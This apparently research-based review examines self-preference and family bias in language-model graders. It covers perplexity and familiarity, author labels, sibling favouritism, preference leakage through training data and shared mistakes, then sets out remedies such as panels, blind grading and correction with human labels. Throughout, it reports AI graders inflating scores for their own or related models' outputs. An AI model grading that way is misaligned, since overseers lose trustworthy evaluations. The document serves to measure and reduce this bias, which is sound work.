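Familiarity could produce self-preference without any recognition. A language model processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it predicted the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th one. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if the probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it gives a high probability, so its own text usually has a low perplexity when measured with that same model.

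Wataoka and colleagues tested eight graders on answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers from different models. When people preferred GPT-4's own answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight graders.

To test whether familiarity was the cause, the researchers sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared how often people and six of the graders chose each answer. Four of the six favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the grader's own answer from those that did not. For the same four graders, the difference in perplexity had about the same effect in both groups, so they favoured predictable answers even when they had not written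 them.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest that graders favour familiar text because of how models learn. Training lowers a model's perplexity on a huge body of text, and later on dialogues chosen to reflect human preferences. Text that still has high perplexity may therefore concern a subject the model learned poorly, so the model scores it lower. On this account, a grader favours its own answers only because they are predictable to it.

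The study's main weakness is that its perplexity test leaves out GPT-4, the most biased grader, because the researchers could not obtain the necessary probabilities. The other two graders in the test, both weak models, did not follow the pattern. Newer Llama models also favoured predictable text more than people did, but the data contained no human votes on these models' own answers, so the researchers could not repeat the comparison between a model's own text and other text.

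### Labels that name the author

A grader can score the same text differently when told who wrote it. Panickssery and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary wrongly labelled as their own, though only on one of the two sets of articles.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* isolates the effect of the label by removing the grader's own writing. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then graded all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence. Although the selections contained none of the models' own wording, a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

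Without labels, seven of the ten graders gave their own selections higher average scores. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other grader also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each grader. They also left out two graders that barely told the selections apart, with at least 81% of their ratings on each quality falling on two neighbouring scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. With all ten graders, the estimate was 0.18 points, but it was no longer significant when the analysis allowed the effect to differ between graders.

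The researchers then took pairs of selections that a grader had scored almost equally, one made by the grader and one by another model. They had the grader score each selection once with the label "your own selection" and once with a label attributing it to "another language model", and repeated every condition three times. On average, a selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the grader's own than when attributed to another model. Its actual source had almost no effect (0.02 points).

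Six graders gave selections higher scores when they were labelled as the grader's own, and lower scores when they were labelled as another model's, than when they had no label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores with either label, but less so with the "own" label.

In a smaller experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and also raised the novelty score, but it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12 points. The label therefore does more than inflate scores, and it may prime the grader to rate a proposal as more original but harder to carry out.

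The label study argues that familiarity can't be an important cause in its experiment, because each grader's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. This is a weak test of the perplexity explanation, because all the selections came from the same ready-made sentences, in shuffled order, so no grader saw wording of its own that it might find predictable. The stronger argument is that familiarity cannot explain why identical material gets a different score under a different label. Labels are a separate cause, and they can enter an evaluation by accident, for example when a model drafts an answer and then grades it in the same conversation. The section on developers covers a label test that Anthropic ran on its own models.

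### Measuring favour between siblings

A model that grades only other models' answers, with the names removed, might still favour those from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's best, but because they are open, the study could record how predictable each answer was to each grader.

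The study used 194 general requests, such as writing and advice questions. For each request, one grader from each of the four families compared the answers from all six pairs of families, in both orders, which produced 9,312 judgments. No model graded its own answers. If a grader chose a different winner when the order was reversed, the pair counted as a tie.

The obvious measure of family preference, a grader's average support for its own family minus its average support for the other three, mostly measured the quality of the family's answers. Across the four families, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of those answers. It made Qwen look strongly biased, at 16 points, and Yi completely fair, but the graders as a whole rated the Qwen model's answers best and the Yi model's worst.

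Comparing the scores that different graders give the same answers shows whether a grader favours its own model family. The Qwen grader gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available points, while the other three graders gave them 54.4%. The Yi grader gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the others gave them 42.1%. Both families scored 7.6 percentage points higher with their own grader.

| Family | Support from its own grader | Average support from the other graders | Obvious measure, in points | Corrected lift, in points |
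|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

(The figures for Llama differ by 0.1 because of rounding.)

The algebra shows why this works. Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the support that grader *j* gives to family *c*. Awuni and colleagues write it as 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + *g*(*j*, *c*), where *b*(*c*) is how much better than average the family does with all graders, and *g*(*j*, *c*) is the extra support it gets from grader *j*. Because each comparison shares out one point, these terms sum to zero across the four families. For a family *f*, the obvious measure equals 4/3 × [*b*(*f*) + *g*(*f*, *f*)], which includes the quality term *b*(*f*). The corrected measure compares graders on the same family, so the quality term cancels and leaves 4/3 × *g*(*f*, *f*).

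The average lift is 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4), and the lift in each family is statistically significant. For scale, 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking based on a model grader. The two measures differ, so this doesn't mean the ranking is wrong.

The evidence for Llama is weaker than its statistically significant result suggests. A grader that gives extra points to its own family has to take them from the others. If the Qwen, Gemma and Yi graders all favour their own families, they score Llama too low, and even a neutral Llama grader will then appear to favour Llama. If they took the points equally from the other families, this alone would give Llama a lift of about 2 points. The 95% interval for Llama's lift runs from 0.7 to 6.0 points, which includes 2, so the Llama grader may have little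 or no family preference. The same effect slightly inflates the other three lifts, but it is too small to account for them.

Awuni and colleagues adjusted for differences in quality, length and style, but this did not reduce the family effect. They also had three researchers in language processing compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing their source. They excluded one researcher for careless work before analysing family preference, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. Adding these human verdicts to the analysis left the family effect almost unchanged. However, agreement between the two researchers was only moderate, so their verdicts could have missed small differences in quality.

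In one robustness check, the lift falls to 3.7 points when the Qwen grader is removed, but this check brings back the quality problem. Qwen's strong answers remain with no Qwen grader to judge them, so they count only towards graders' support for other families. The fall may therefore not mean that Qwen causes much of the effect. Another check used the smaller model in each family as the grader, at higher numerical precision, and the average lift was 6.6 points. The main run used the larger models as graders, so the smaller ones presumably wrote the answers. If so, this check included self-grading and is not independent evidence that graders favour sibling models.

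The lift may also be larger than 6.7 points on pairs that the graders judge consistently. The graders reversed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order changed, and Gemma did so in 79%. These pairs count as ties, which hides any family preference in them. The lift was 21 points among the remaining pairs, but Qwen contributed far more of these than Gemma, so it is not a fair estimate for the whole panel.

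### How much predictability explains

The four-family study also tests the familiarity explanation. Text from a grader's own model family was much easier for it to predict than text from other families. On average, a grader gave tokens a probability of about 50% in its own family's answers and about 25% in other families' answers, which correspond to perplexities of roughly 2 and 4.

Awuni and colleagues then tested how much of the family preference this difference accounted for. They used a regression to predict a grader's support for an answer from several features, including whether the grader and the answer's author belong to the same family. The coefficient for a shared family was 0.299, which multiplies the odds of support by about 1.35. After they added the difference in predictability between the two answers, the coefficient fell by 61% to 0.116, which multiplies the odds by about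 1.12. The remaining effect was still significant.

The researchers give three reasons not to conclude that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. First, adding a variable to this type of regression can change the coefficients even if that variable is not the mechanism behind the effect. Second, something else could cause both the predictability and the high score. For example, two sibling models may have learned the same way of laying out an answer, which makes the text predictable, and may separately have learned to rate that layout highly. Third, predictable text may have real qualities that the grader is right to reward.

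An experiment could show whether predictability causes the family preference by making answers more or less predictable to the grader while keeping their quality the same. Until someone runs one, the 61% is evidence only that the two are closely linked. The measurement also covered just the first 400 characters of each answer, which may not represent the rest.

### Family preference in commercial models

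*Play Favorites* extends the evidence to commercial models and to direct grading, where the grader scores one answer at a time. Its researchers, at Amazon Web Services, had nine models answer 596 requests and then score all the answers. Three trained people also scored each answer on six qualities, including helpfulness and conciseness. The researchers fitted a regression of this form:

grader's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *c* × own + *d* × family

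"Own" is 1 when the grader wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 when another model from the grader's family wrote it. The values of *a* and *b* account for a grader that is stricter than people or less sensitive to quality, so *c* is the extra score the grader gives its own answers and *d* is the extra score it gives answers from other models in its family. The full version also adjusts for which of the six qualities is being scored.

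Claude and GPT graders scored models from their own families higher than human scores justified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, did this for both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama and Mistral graders showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly for faithfulness to the source text. The strongest graders' self-preference was around 0.02, with most average scores between 0.90 and 1.00. This is small, but about the same as the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

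Errors in the human scores could exaggerate these effects. If the scores measure quality imperfectly, the regression corrects for only part of a strong model's real advantage, and the rest can look like bias. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement was low after allowing for chance. When the researchers removed the two weakest models, every estimate of self-preference shrank slightly, as one would expect if part of the apparent bias were a real difference in quality. However, the results stayed similar when they replaced the human scores with scores from graders in an uninvolved model family.

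### Preference passed on through training data

A grader can also favour a model from another developer if that model learned from the grader's outputs, which Li and colleagues call preference leakage. In their main experiment, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three original models then compared the trained copies on two sets of test questions.

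The leakage score measures how much two graders favour their own students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60%, while Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the average of this excess for the two graders. When the students are evenly matched, a score of 20% means that the two graders' win rates for the same student differ by 20 points.

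Li and colleagues tested how the type of relationship matters by varying the link between the grader and the model that produced the training data. They used Mistral student models and the graders from OpenAI and Google.

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The grader itself | 23.6% |
| A model that had learned from the grader, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model that had learned from the grader, using different prompts | 22.3% |
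| A different model in the grader's series | 8.9% |
| A model in the grader's family but from a different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the grader's outputs trained one model, that model's outputs trained another, and the grader still favoured the second model almost as much as one trained directly on its own outputs. The last row is harder to interpret because its graders, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker than the others. The low score could partly reflect less consistent grading instead of a more distant relationship between the grader and the model.

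Leakage depends heavily on how the student learns. The leakage score was 23.6% when the student learned to imitate the grader's answers, 5.2% when it learned from the grader's choices between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when it saw four sample answers in its prompt without any training. Mixing in data from other sources reduced the leakage in proportion, but there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

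Much of the preference comes from style and formatting, though a good deal remains when either is removed. The researchers had another model rewrite the students' answers to neutralise one feature at a time while keeping the meaning. For the GPT and Gemini pair, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, and to 9.8% without the original formatting. For the Llama and Gemini pair, either change reduced it only from about 19% to 15%. Changing individual words made less difference for both pairs.

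Unlike the other pairs, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7% for the two types of student. This doesn't prove that they are fair, because the score measures how far the graders disagree about the students and would also be near zero if both had the same bias. All the high scores in the main experiment involve Gemini, which may have had more distinctive habits than the other two.

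### Shared mistakes

Style matters less when a question has a right answer, but a grader without an answer key can still mark a related model's wrong answers as correct because it makes the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Simply counting agreement would not work, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

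CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly and their answers are independent, they will both be right 25% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 8% of the time, so their expected agreement is 33%. If they actually agree on 60% of the questions, CAPA is (0.60 − 0.33) / 0.67, or 0.4. A value of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models with the same accuracy would. The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence by using the probabilities they assign to each option.

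The researchers tested models on 8,707 difficult questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. Models answered each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each grader. Nine graders then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. Models that were more similar to a grader tended to get higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84.

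Some of this correlation is legitimate, since a capable model tends to be both more accurate and more similar to a capable grader. Adjusting for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they remained significant for all nine graders. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's as correct, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored only 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. The adjustment is imperfect because a model may be better at written answers than at multiple choice, or the reverse.

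A grader from another developer can have this problem too, because unrelated models can make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Hiding the author or rewriting the answer does not address shared mistakes, but an answer key or a program that checks the result does, because the grader no longer has to rely on its own knowledge. Consistent with this, Roytburg and colleagues found that much apparent self-preference comes from questions the grader itself gets wrong.

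### Evidence for a weaker family effect

Graders do not always clearly favour related models. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) had models with different trained characters grade the same stories. A grader's character changed its scores, but it only slightly favoured stories from its own character or family. Graders were also no better at recognising the author's character when the author belonged to their own family.

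These findings are compatible with a real family preference that varies in size. They also show that graders can disagree for reasons unrelated to family. If one grader is stricter with every story, the scores fall but the ranking stays the same. A team that compares two graders' scores for only one model could mistake this strictness for bias against that model, so it needs to compare their scores for several models.

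A shared developer is only a rough guide to how much a grader will favour another model. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o have the same developer but differ greatly in age and ability. Two models from different developers may also have been trained on the same outputs. Comparing the models' mistakes and measuring how predictable the other model's text is to the grader can reveal a connection that isn't clear from their names.

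## Choosing a grader and reducing the bias that remains

Grading with an ordinary program keeps a language model's preferences from distorting the score, so a team should first find out how much of the grading a program can do. For the rest, it needs a competent grader with no known relation to the subject models, and a way to reduce or correct the remaining bias.

### Checks that need no grader

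A team can often have a script grade more of its evaluation by changing the questions, for example by asking for a final figure as well as an explanation. A script checks only the cases its writer thought of, so a program can pass every unit test (a trial run on a chosen input) and still fail on an input nobody tried. If the subject model wrote both the program and the tests, it may have overlooked the same case in both.

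Proof checkers can grade mathematical proofs. In a system such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a programming language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Neither the author's identity nor the style of the proof affects the outcome.

A single release can contain hundreds of outputs to check. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October, covering 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of them for errors less than 24 hours later. If a manuscript comes with proof code, anyone can run the checker to confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement. Otherwise, a person or a model has to read the argument, and a model related to the one that wrote it may make the same mistakes.

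Lean does not check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* draws this distinction for ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs in August 2026. The formal statement can differ from the intended one in small ways. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a statement that involves subtraction may be easier to prove than the problem it is meant to represent. A statement can also include conditions that nothing satisfies, and then any conclusion follows.

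Someone who knows the field therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. They should also check that the file has no unproved placeholders or extra axioms. Having a person finalize the formal statement before the subject model starts work is safer still. Passing the checker does not show that a result is new or important, so a team that asks a language model to judge those things still needs the precautions below.

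### An unrelated grader

For every subject model and candidate grader, the team should record the developer, the series, the model it was built from and any known sources of training data. The team can look for these in technical reports, model cards and licences. If those documents don't mention training data, the team should enter "unknown", because a missing record doesn't show that two models are unrelated. The team can then compare the two models' mistakes and measure how predictable the subject's text is to the grader, as described in the previous section.

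Using a sibling instead of the subject model is a poor compromise. Pombal and colleagues found that on the programming test LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 was 11.9 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed program by its sibling GPT-oss-120B as one by an unrelated model. With the roles reversed, the ratio was 9.0, higher than the 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B grading its own programs.

A weak grader can distort scores more than self-grading does, even if it is unrelated to the model it grades. On HealthBench, GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points, while the small Gemma 3 4B lowered GPT-5's score by 12.5 points and the larger Gemma 3 27B lowered it by 7.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 was within 1 point of the reference score. The reference is imperfect, but the gap is too large to ignore. A team should first rule out graders that can't do the task, then choose among the rest by lineage.

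Sometimes every strong grader is related to one of the subject models. If the study compares models in pairs, the team can use a different grader for each pair. With one subject model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a Google grader can compare the OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the other two pairs can be handled the same way, so that no grader judges a model from its own company. Differences in strictness between graders cancel because each grader is equally strict with both models in a pair. But graders may also prefer different kinds of answers, and a ranking that combines the three pairs will reflect some of those differences.

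A related grader can also provide useful evidence if its bias works against the result. If model A beats model B when the grader is from B's family, favouritism towards that family can't explain A's win. But the team has to measure the direction of the bias first, because some graders give their own family lower scores.

### A panel of graders

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) proposed replacing a single grader with a panel of different models, and panels have since become a standard remedy. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that Google now advises companies to run at least two different models on the same output. Two graders can reveal a disagreement, but a third is needed to settle it. Running the same grader three times is no substitute for a panel, because each run has the same bias.

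Averaging scores across several graders reduces the bias of a related grader but does not remove it. If one of three graders is related to a model and scores it 6 points too high, and the other two add no bias, the model's average score is still 2 points too high. With one related grader in five, the average is 1.2 points too high. In general, if *k* of *m* graders are related to the model and each scores it *L* points too high, its average rises by *kL*/*m* points.

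A majority vote limits the effect of a single biased grader more than an average does. Suppose three graders judge outputs that should fail, and make their mistakes independently. Two are unrelated to the subject model, and each wrongly passes 10% of the outputs. The third is related to it and wrongly passes 30%. The first two both pass 1% of the outputs and disagree on 18%, and the third grader's vote matters only when they disagree. The panel therefore wrongly passes 1% + 0.18 × 30%, or 6.4%, compared with 2.8% if the third grader's error rate were also 10%. The related grader's bias adds 3.6 percentage points under a majority vote, but would add 6.7 if the three verdicts were averaged.

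The calculation depends on the graders' mistakes being independent. If the two unrelated graders always made the same mistakes, they would still outvote the third every time, but the panel would wrongly pass 10% of the outputs, no better than either of them alone.

Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five models from different families: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. The table shows the results on LiveCodeBench. Each ratio compares wrong passes for one model's programs with wrong passes for programs by models outside its family.

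| Whose programs | Ratio when the model grades alone | Ratio when the panel votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The panel cut GPT-5's ratio by almost four-fifths, but the ratio stayed well above 1. GPT-5's own vote can't explain all of what remains, because a majority takes three votes, so at least two unrelated graders made the same mistake whenever the panel wrongly passed one of GPT-5's programs. GPT-5's few failures are probably harder to spot than those of weaker models, which would also explain why the panel's ratios for Llama and Gemma are below 1. The researchers confirmed that the graders share mistakes by looking only at tests that every model had failed. The graders agreed more often than chance would predict, and since the correct verdict was always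 "fail", the extra agreement could only come from passing the same bad programs.

On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the panel reduced GPT-5's ratio from 1.47 to 1.10, but neither this reduction nor any of the others was statistically significant.

This study doesn't make clear what makes a good panel. Pombal and colleagues conclude from a regression over 2,497 possible panels that accurate members matter most and a mix of families matters somewhat. But the regression predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, so it can't show how voting changes them. Its coefficients also contradict the conclusion about accuracy, since more accurate panels have higher average ratios. The arithmetic above gives a better reason to mix families, which is that mixing keeps the share of related votes small.

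*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) went further and adjusted each grader's verdicts towards the panel's consensus. A small neural network compares both answers with the grader's own answer to the question, then sets how much the verdict counts. Graders' scores for their own answers differed from the other graders' average by between −21% and +56% before the adjustment, and by between −15% and +4% afterwards. This narrower range is expected, because the method trains for agreement. The rise in average correlation with human rankings, from 0.65 to 0.81 on 100 new prompts, is better evidence that the method works. Zhang and colleagues warn that if most of the graders share a bias, such as a taste for long answers, the consensus will contain it too.

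### Blind grading

Every study should remove the author's name from each answer before grading, because a label alone can change a score and removing it takes little effort. A script can also remove most of the other clues within the answer, such as a model's name, a reference to its developer or a habitual closing line. But nearly all the self-preference described so far appeared in tests that showed no names, so the wording and content of an answer must be enough to produce the bias.

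Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce self-preference by disguising the wording of the grader's own answers. They had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and give a reason for each choice. A grader then compared its own answer with another model's, in both orders, on questions where only one of the two answers was right. Before some of these comparisons, a separate model replaced two words in the grader's answer with synonyms.

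The small change had a measurable effect. The table gives results for four of the nine graders. The first two columns of figures cover questions where the grader's own answer was wrong, and the last two cover all questions.

| Grader | Chose its own wrong answer | After two synonym swaps | Recognised its own answer | After two synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
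| Kimi-K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The swaps removed 3 to 7 points, and three of the four graders still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to weaker self-recognition. Mistral-Small doesn't fit this explanation well, since it rarely recognised its own answers but improved the most.

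The swaps do not seem to have worked by making the answers worse. Thirty human annotators compared 500 answers before and after the swaps and found no difference in quality. Graders also reacted much less to the same swaps when both answers came from other models. Accuracy across all the questions rose for six of the nine graders but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, so the swaps must also have removed some of its correct votes for its own answers.

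Rewriting the whole answer had the opposite effect. Mahbub and Feng asked each grader to paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers would be in the grader's own style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose, and so did self-recognition. They attribute this to the grader choosing the answer it agreed with once the difference in style was gone. The other model's answer was the correct one, so part of the rise may also have come from graders garbling an answer they had misunderstood. The human quality check focused mainly on the synonym swaps, so it does little to rule this out.

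A further test separated style from belief by swapping the two models' reasoning. The grader received the option it had chosen with the other model's reasoning, and the other model's option with its own reasoning. The three larger graders accepted the correct option more often when their own reasoning accompanied it, while the weaker graders tended to keep their original choice. Both style and belief therefore affect the verdict, and disguising an answer's style does not hide what it claims.

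Disguise may work better for code, where an automatic check can confirm that the meaning has not changed. Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle programs written by two Llama graders and discarded the 2% whose output no longer matched. After the restyling, the graders judged their own faulty programs more accurately in eight of the 12 combinations of grader and opponent, and equally well in the other four. Some combinations probably included only a dozen or so programs.

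There are two reasons for caution before using these swaps in a real study. First, the researchers changed only the grader's own answer. A fair study would have to treat both answers alike, and nobody has yet shown that swaps in both work as well. Second, when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the original comparison with their control for poor judgement, only one of three graders still favoured its own answers, so the swaps may partly be correcting a problem that a more competent grader would not have.

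### Changing the grading task

Pombal and colleagues reported much more self-preference on IFEval with pairwise grading than with direct or rubric grading. A grader may recognise its own answer more easily when it is shown beside another model's. A team that can choose the grading format can therefore start by having the grader check each answer against a list of specific criteria instead of asking which answer is better.

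If the study needs pairwise verdicts, the grader can compare the answers on one quality at a time. Yang, Hu and colleagues had graders choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This may help because a familiar style can sway a general impression more easily than a judgment about accuracy alone. On pairs of equally good answers, the method reduced the bias of four strongly biased graders by 31.5% on average, and they remained about as good at telling clearly better answers from worse ones.

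Most of that average comes from one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from about 31 points to 9. The other three must have improved by only 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the average. Two of those three were Gemma models. The researchers did not try the method on graders with little bias, where it might do nothing or introduce errors.

Separate questions also don't guarantee separate judgements. *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, a 2025 study of popular benchmarks that use model graders, tested how well a grader's overall verdict follows from its scores on the individual criteria, and found that many graders do not keep to the marking scheme they receive. A script, not the grader, should therefore calculate the overall verdict. Google's guidance, as Lagonsin describes it, recommends a separate evaluator for each criterion, so that polished writing does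 not raise the score for factual accuracy. On IFEval, though, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when graders saw one criterion at a time than when they saw the whole list. A team should try both versions on its own material.

Another option is to drop the criteria on which graders disagree. Pombal and colleagues found that this lowered average self-preference on IFEval. The test is better without the disputed criteria if they are vague, but they may also be the difficult ones that separate good models from mediocre ones. Dropping them does not remove mistakes that all the graders share, because those mistakes cause no disagreement. The team should set the threshold for dropping a criterion before it sees any model's score, or it could choose the criteria that favour some models over others.

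Every pairwise study should still present each pair in both orders, although this doubles the number of calls to the grader and corrects only for position bias. It should also report how often the two verdicts conflicted. Mahbub and Feng discarded the conflicting pairs, which leaves a different set of questions for each grader and makes the graders harder to compare.

The evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces self-preference is weak. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking graders to reason before giving a verdict reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it in others, especially for Qwen models and on factual questions. Yang, Hu and colleagues also saw slight increases. Pombal and colleagues varied how much reasoning two commercial models did on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 at every level. Reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% to 92%,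 but it also raised the model's ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6. The model may have improved more at finding other models' failures than at finding its own. Reasoning is worth using for accuracy, but it does not reliably make a grader fairer.

Researchers can also alter the grader's internal computations. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In a method known as steering, researchers find a pattern in these numbers that accompanies self-preference and subtract it while the model is grading. This requires access to the model's internals, which commercial developers do not usually give. Steering is also imprecise so far. Mahbub and Feng report that in an earlier experiment by Roytburg and other researchers, it reversed about half of the votes that graders had rightly given to their own answers.

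### Correcting the score with human labels

A team can correct any grader's score by having people label a sample of the outputs and adjusting for the difference between their labels and the grader's. This is worthwhile even when the grader is unrelated to the model being graded. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges*, tested 13 graders and found that even the best differed from human scores by up to 5 points.

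A grader might pass 72% of 1,000 outputs from one subject model. People then label a separate random sample of 200 outputs from the same model, and the grader marks those too. It passes 20 outputs that the people failed and fails 8 that they passed. That is a net 12 too many passes out of 200, or 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 66%.

The uncertainty comes from both samples:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + *s*²/*n*)

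Here *p* is the grader's pass rate, *N* is the number of outputs that only the grader marked, and *n* is the number that people labelled as well. *s*² is the variance of the difference between the grader's verdict and the human one, which equals the share of disagreements minus the square of the net overstatement, or 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.136. The standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28/1,000 + 0.136/200), or about 3 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 60% to 72%. Without the correction it would run from 69% to 75%, which is narrower but centred on the grader's overstated pass rate.

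The grader adds little in this example. With the 200 human labels alone, the standard error would have been 3.3 points, and the grader's thousand extra verdicts reduce it by about as much as 54 more human labels would. A grader that agreed with people on more individual outputs would help more, even though the team can correct the average either way. If the grader had wrongly passed 13 outputs and wrongly failed 1, the correction would still be 6 points, but the standard error would fall to 2.3 points, which is what about 420 human labels alone would give.

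More labels also help. With the original grader, reaching a standard error of 2 points would take about 690.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The labelled outputs are a random sample of the same kind as the other 1,000. If the team picks the interesting or difficult ones, the correction will be wrong.
- The human labels are accurate enough to stand in for the truth, and the labellers see neither the author's name nor the grader's verdict.
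- The grader's version, settings and prompt are the same for both sets.
- The outputs are independent. If several answer the same question, the team has to resample by question, and the interval will usually be wider.

A correction for one subject model does not carry over to another. In the example, the grader wrongly passed 20 of the 68 bad outputs (29%) and wrongly failed 8 of the 132 good ones (6%). If a weaker model's true pass rate were 40%, the same error rates would produce a measured pass rate of 55%, an overstatement of 15 points instead of 6. The team could allow for this by basing the correction on the two error rates instead of the net difference. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a method of this kind that used five human-labelled datasets and reduced the largest error to 1.2%, about half that of the best panel of 14 models.

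Self-preference complicates this, because a biased grader has different error rates for its own outputs and for other models'. The safest approach is to label a sample of each subject model's outputs. If the estimates for two models each have a standard error of 3 points and the samples are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of about 4 points, so a study of this size could not reliably detect a gap of 5 points.

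The labels also show whether the grader is accurate. According to Google's guidance, simple agreement can be misleading when most outputs are acceptable. If 95% of outputs should pass, a grader that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time but detects no failures. Measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance avoid this problem, as does reporting separately how often the grader passes bad outputs and how often it fails good ones.

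The table lists the remedies in the order in which a team should consider them.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests, answer keys, proof checkers | Strong, because no grader is involved | Writing the tests or formal statements | The test or statement may not match what the team wants to know |
| Competent, unrelated grader | Strong evidence that relatives can be biased | Checking lineage and skill | Hidden links through training data, shared mistakes |
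| Panel from different families | Cut GPT-5's ratio from 20.2 to 4.2 on code, with no significant change on IFEval | One set of calls for each grader | Mistakes that most of the panel shares |
| Removing names | Labels alone change scores | Almost none | Style and content still reveal or favour the author |
| Swapping synonyms | 3 to 7 points fewer votes for wrong answers in four graders | One extra model call per answer | Most of the bias remains, and no test of changing both answers |
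| Grading one quality at a time | 31.5% average reduction in four graders, mostly from one of them | Longer prompts and replies | Scores on separate qualities may still move together |
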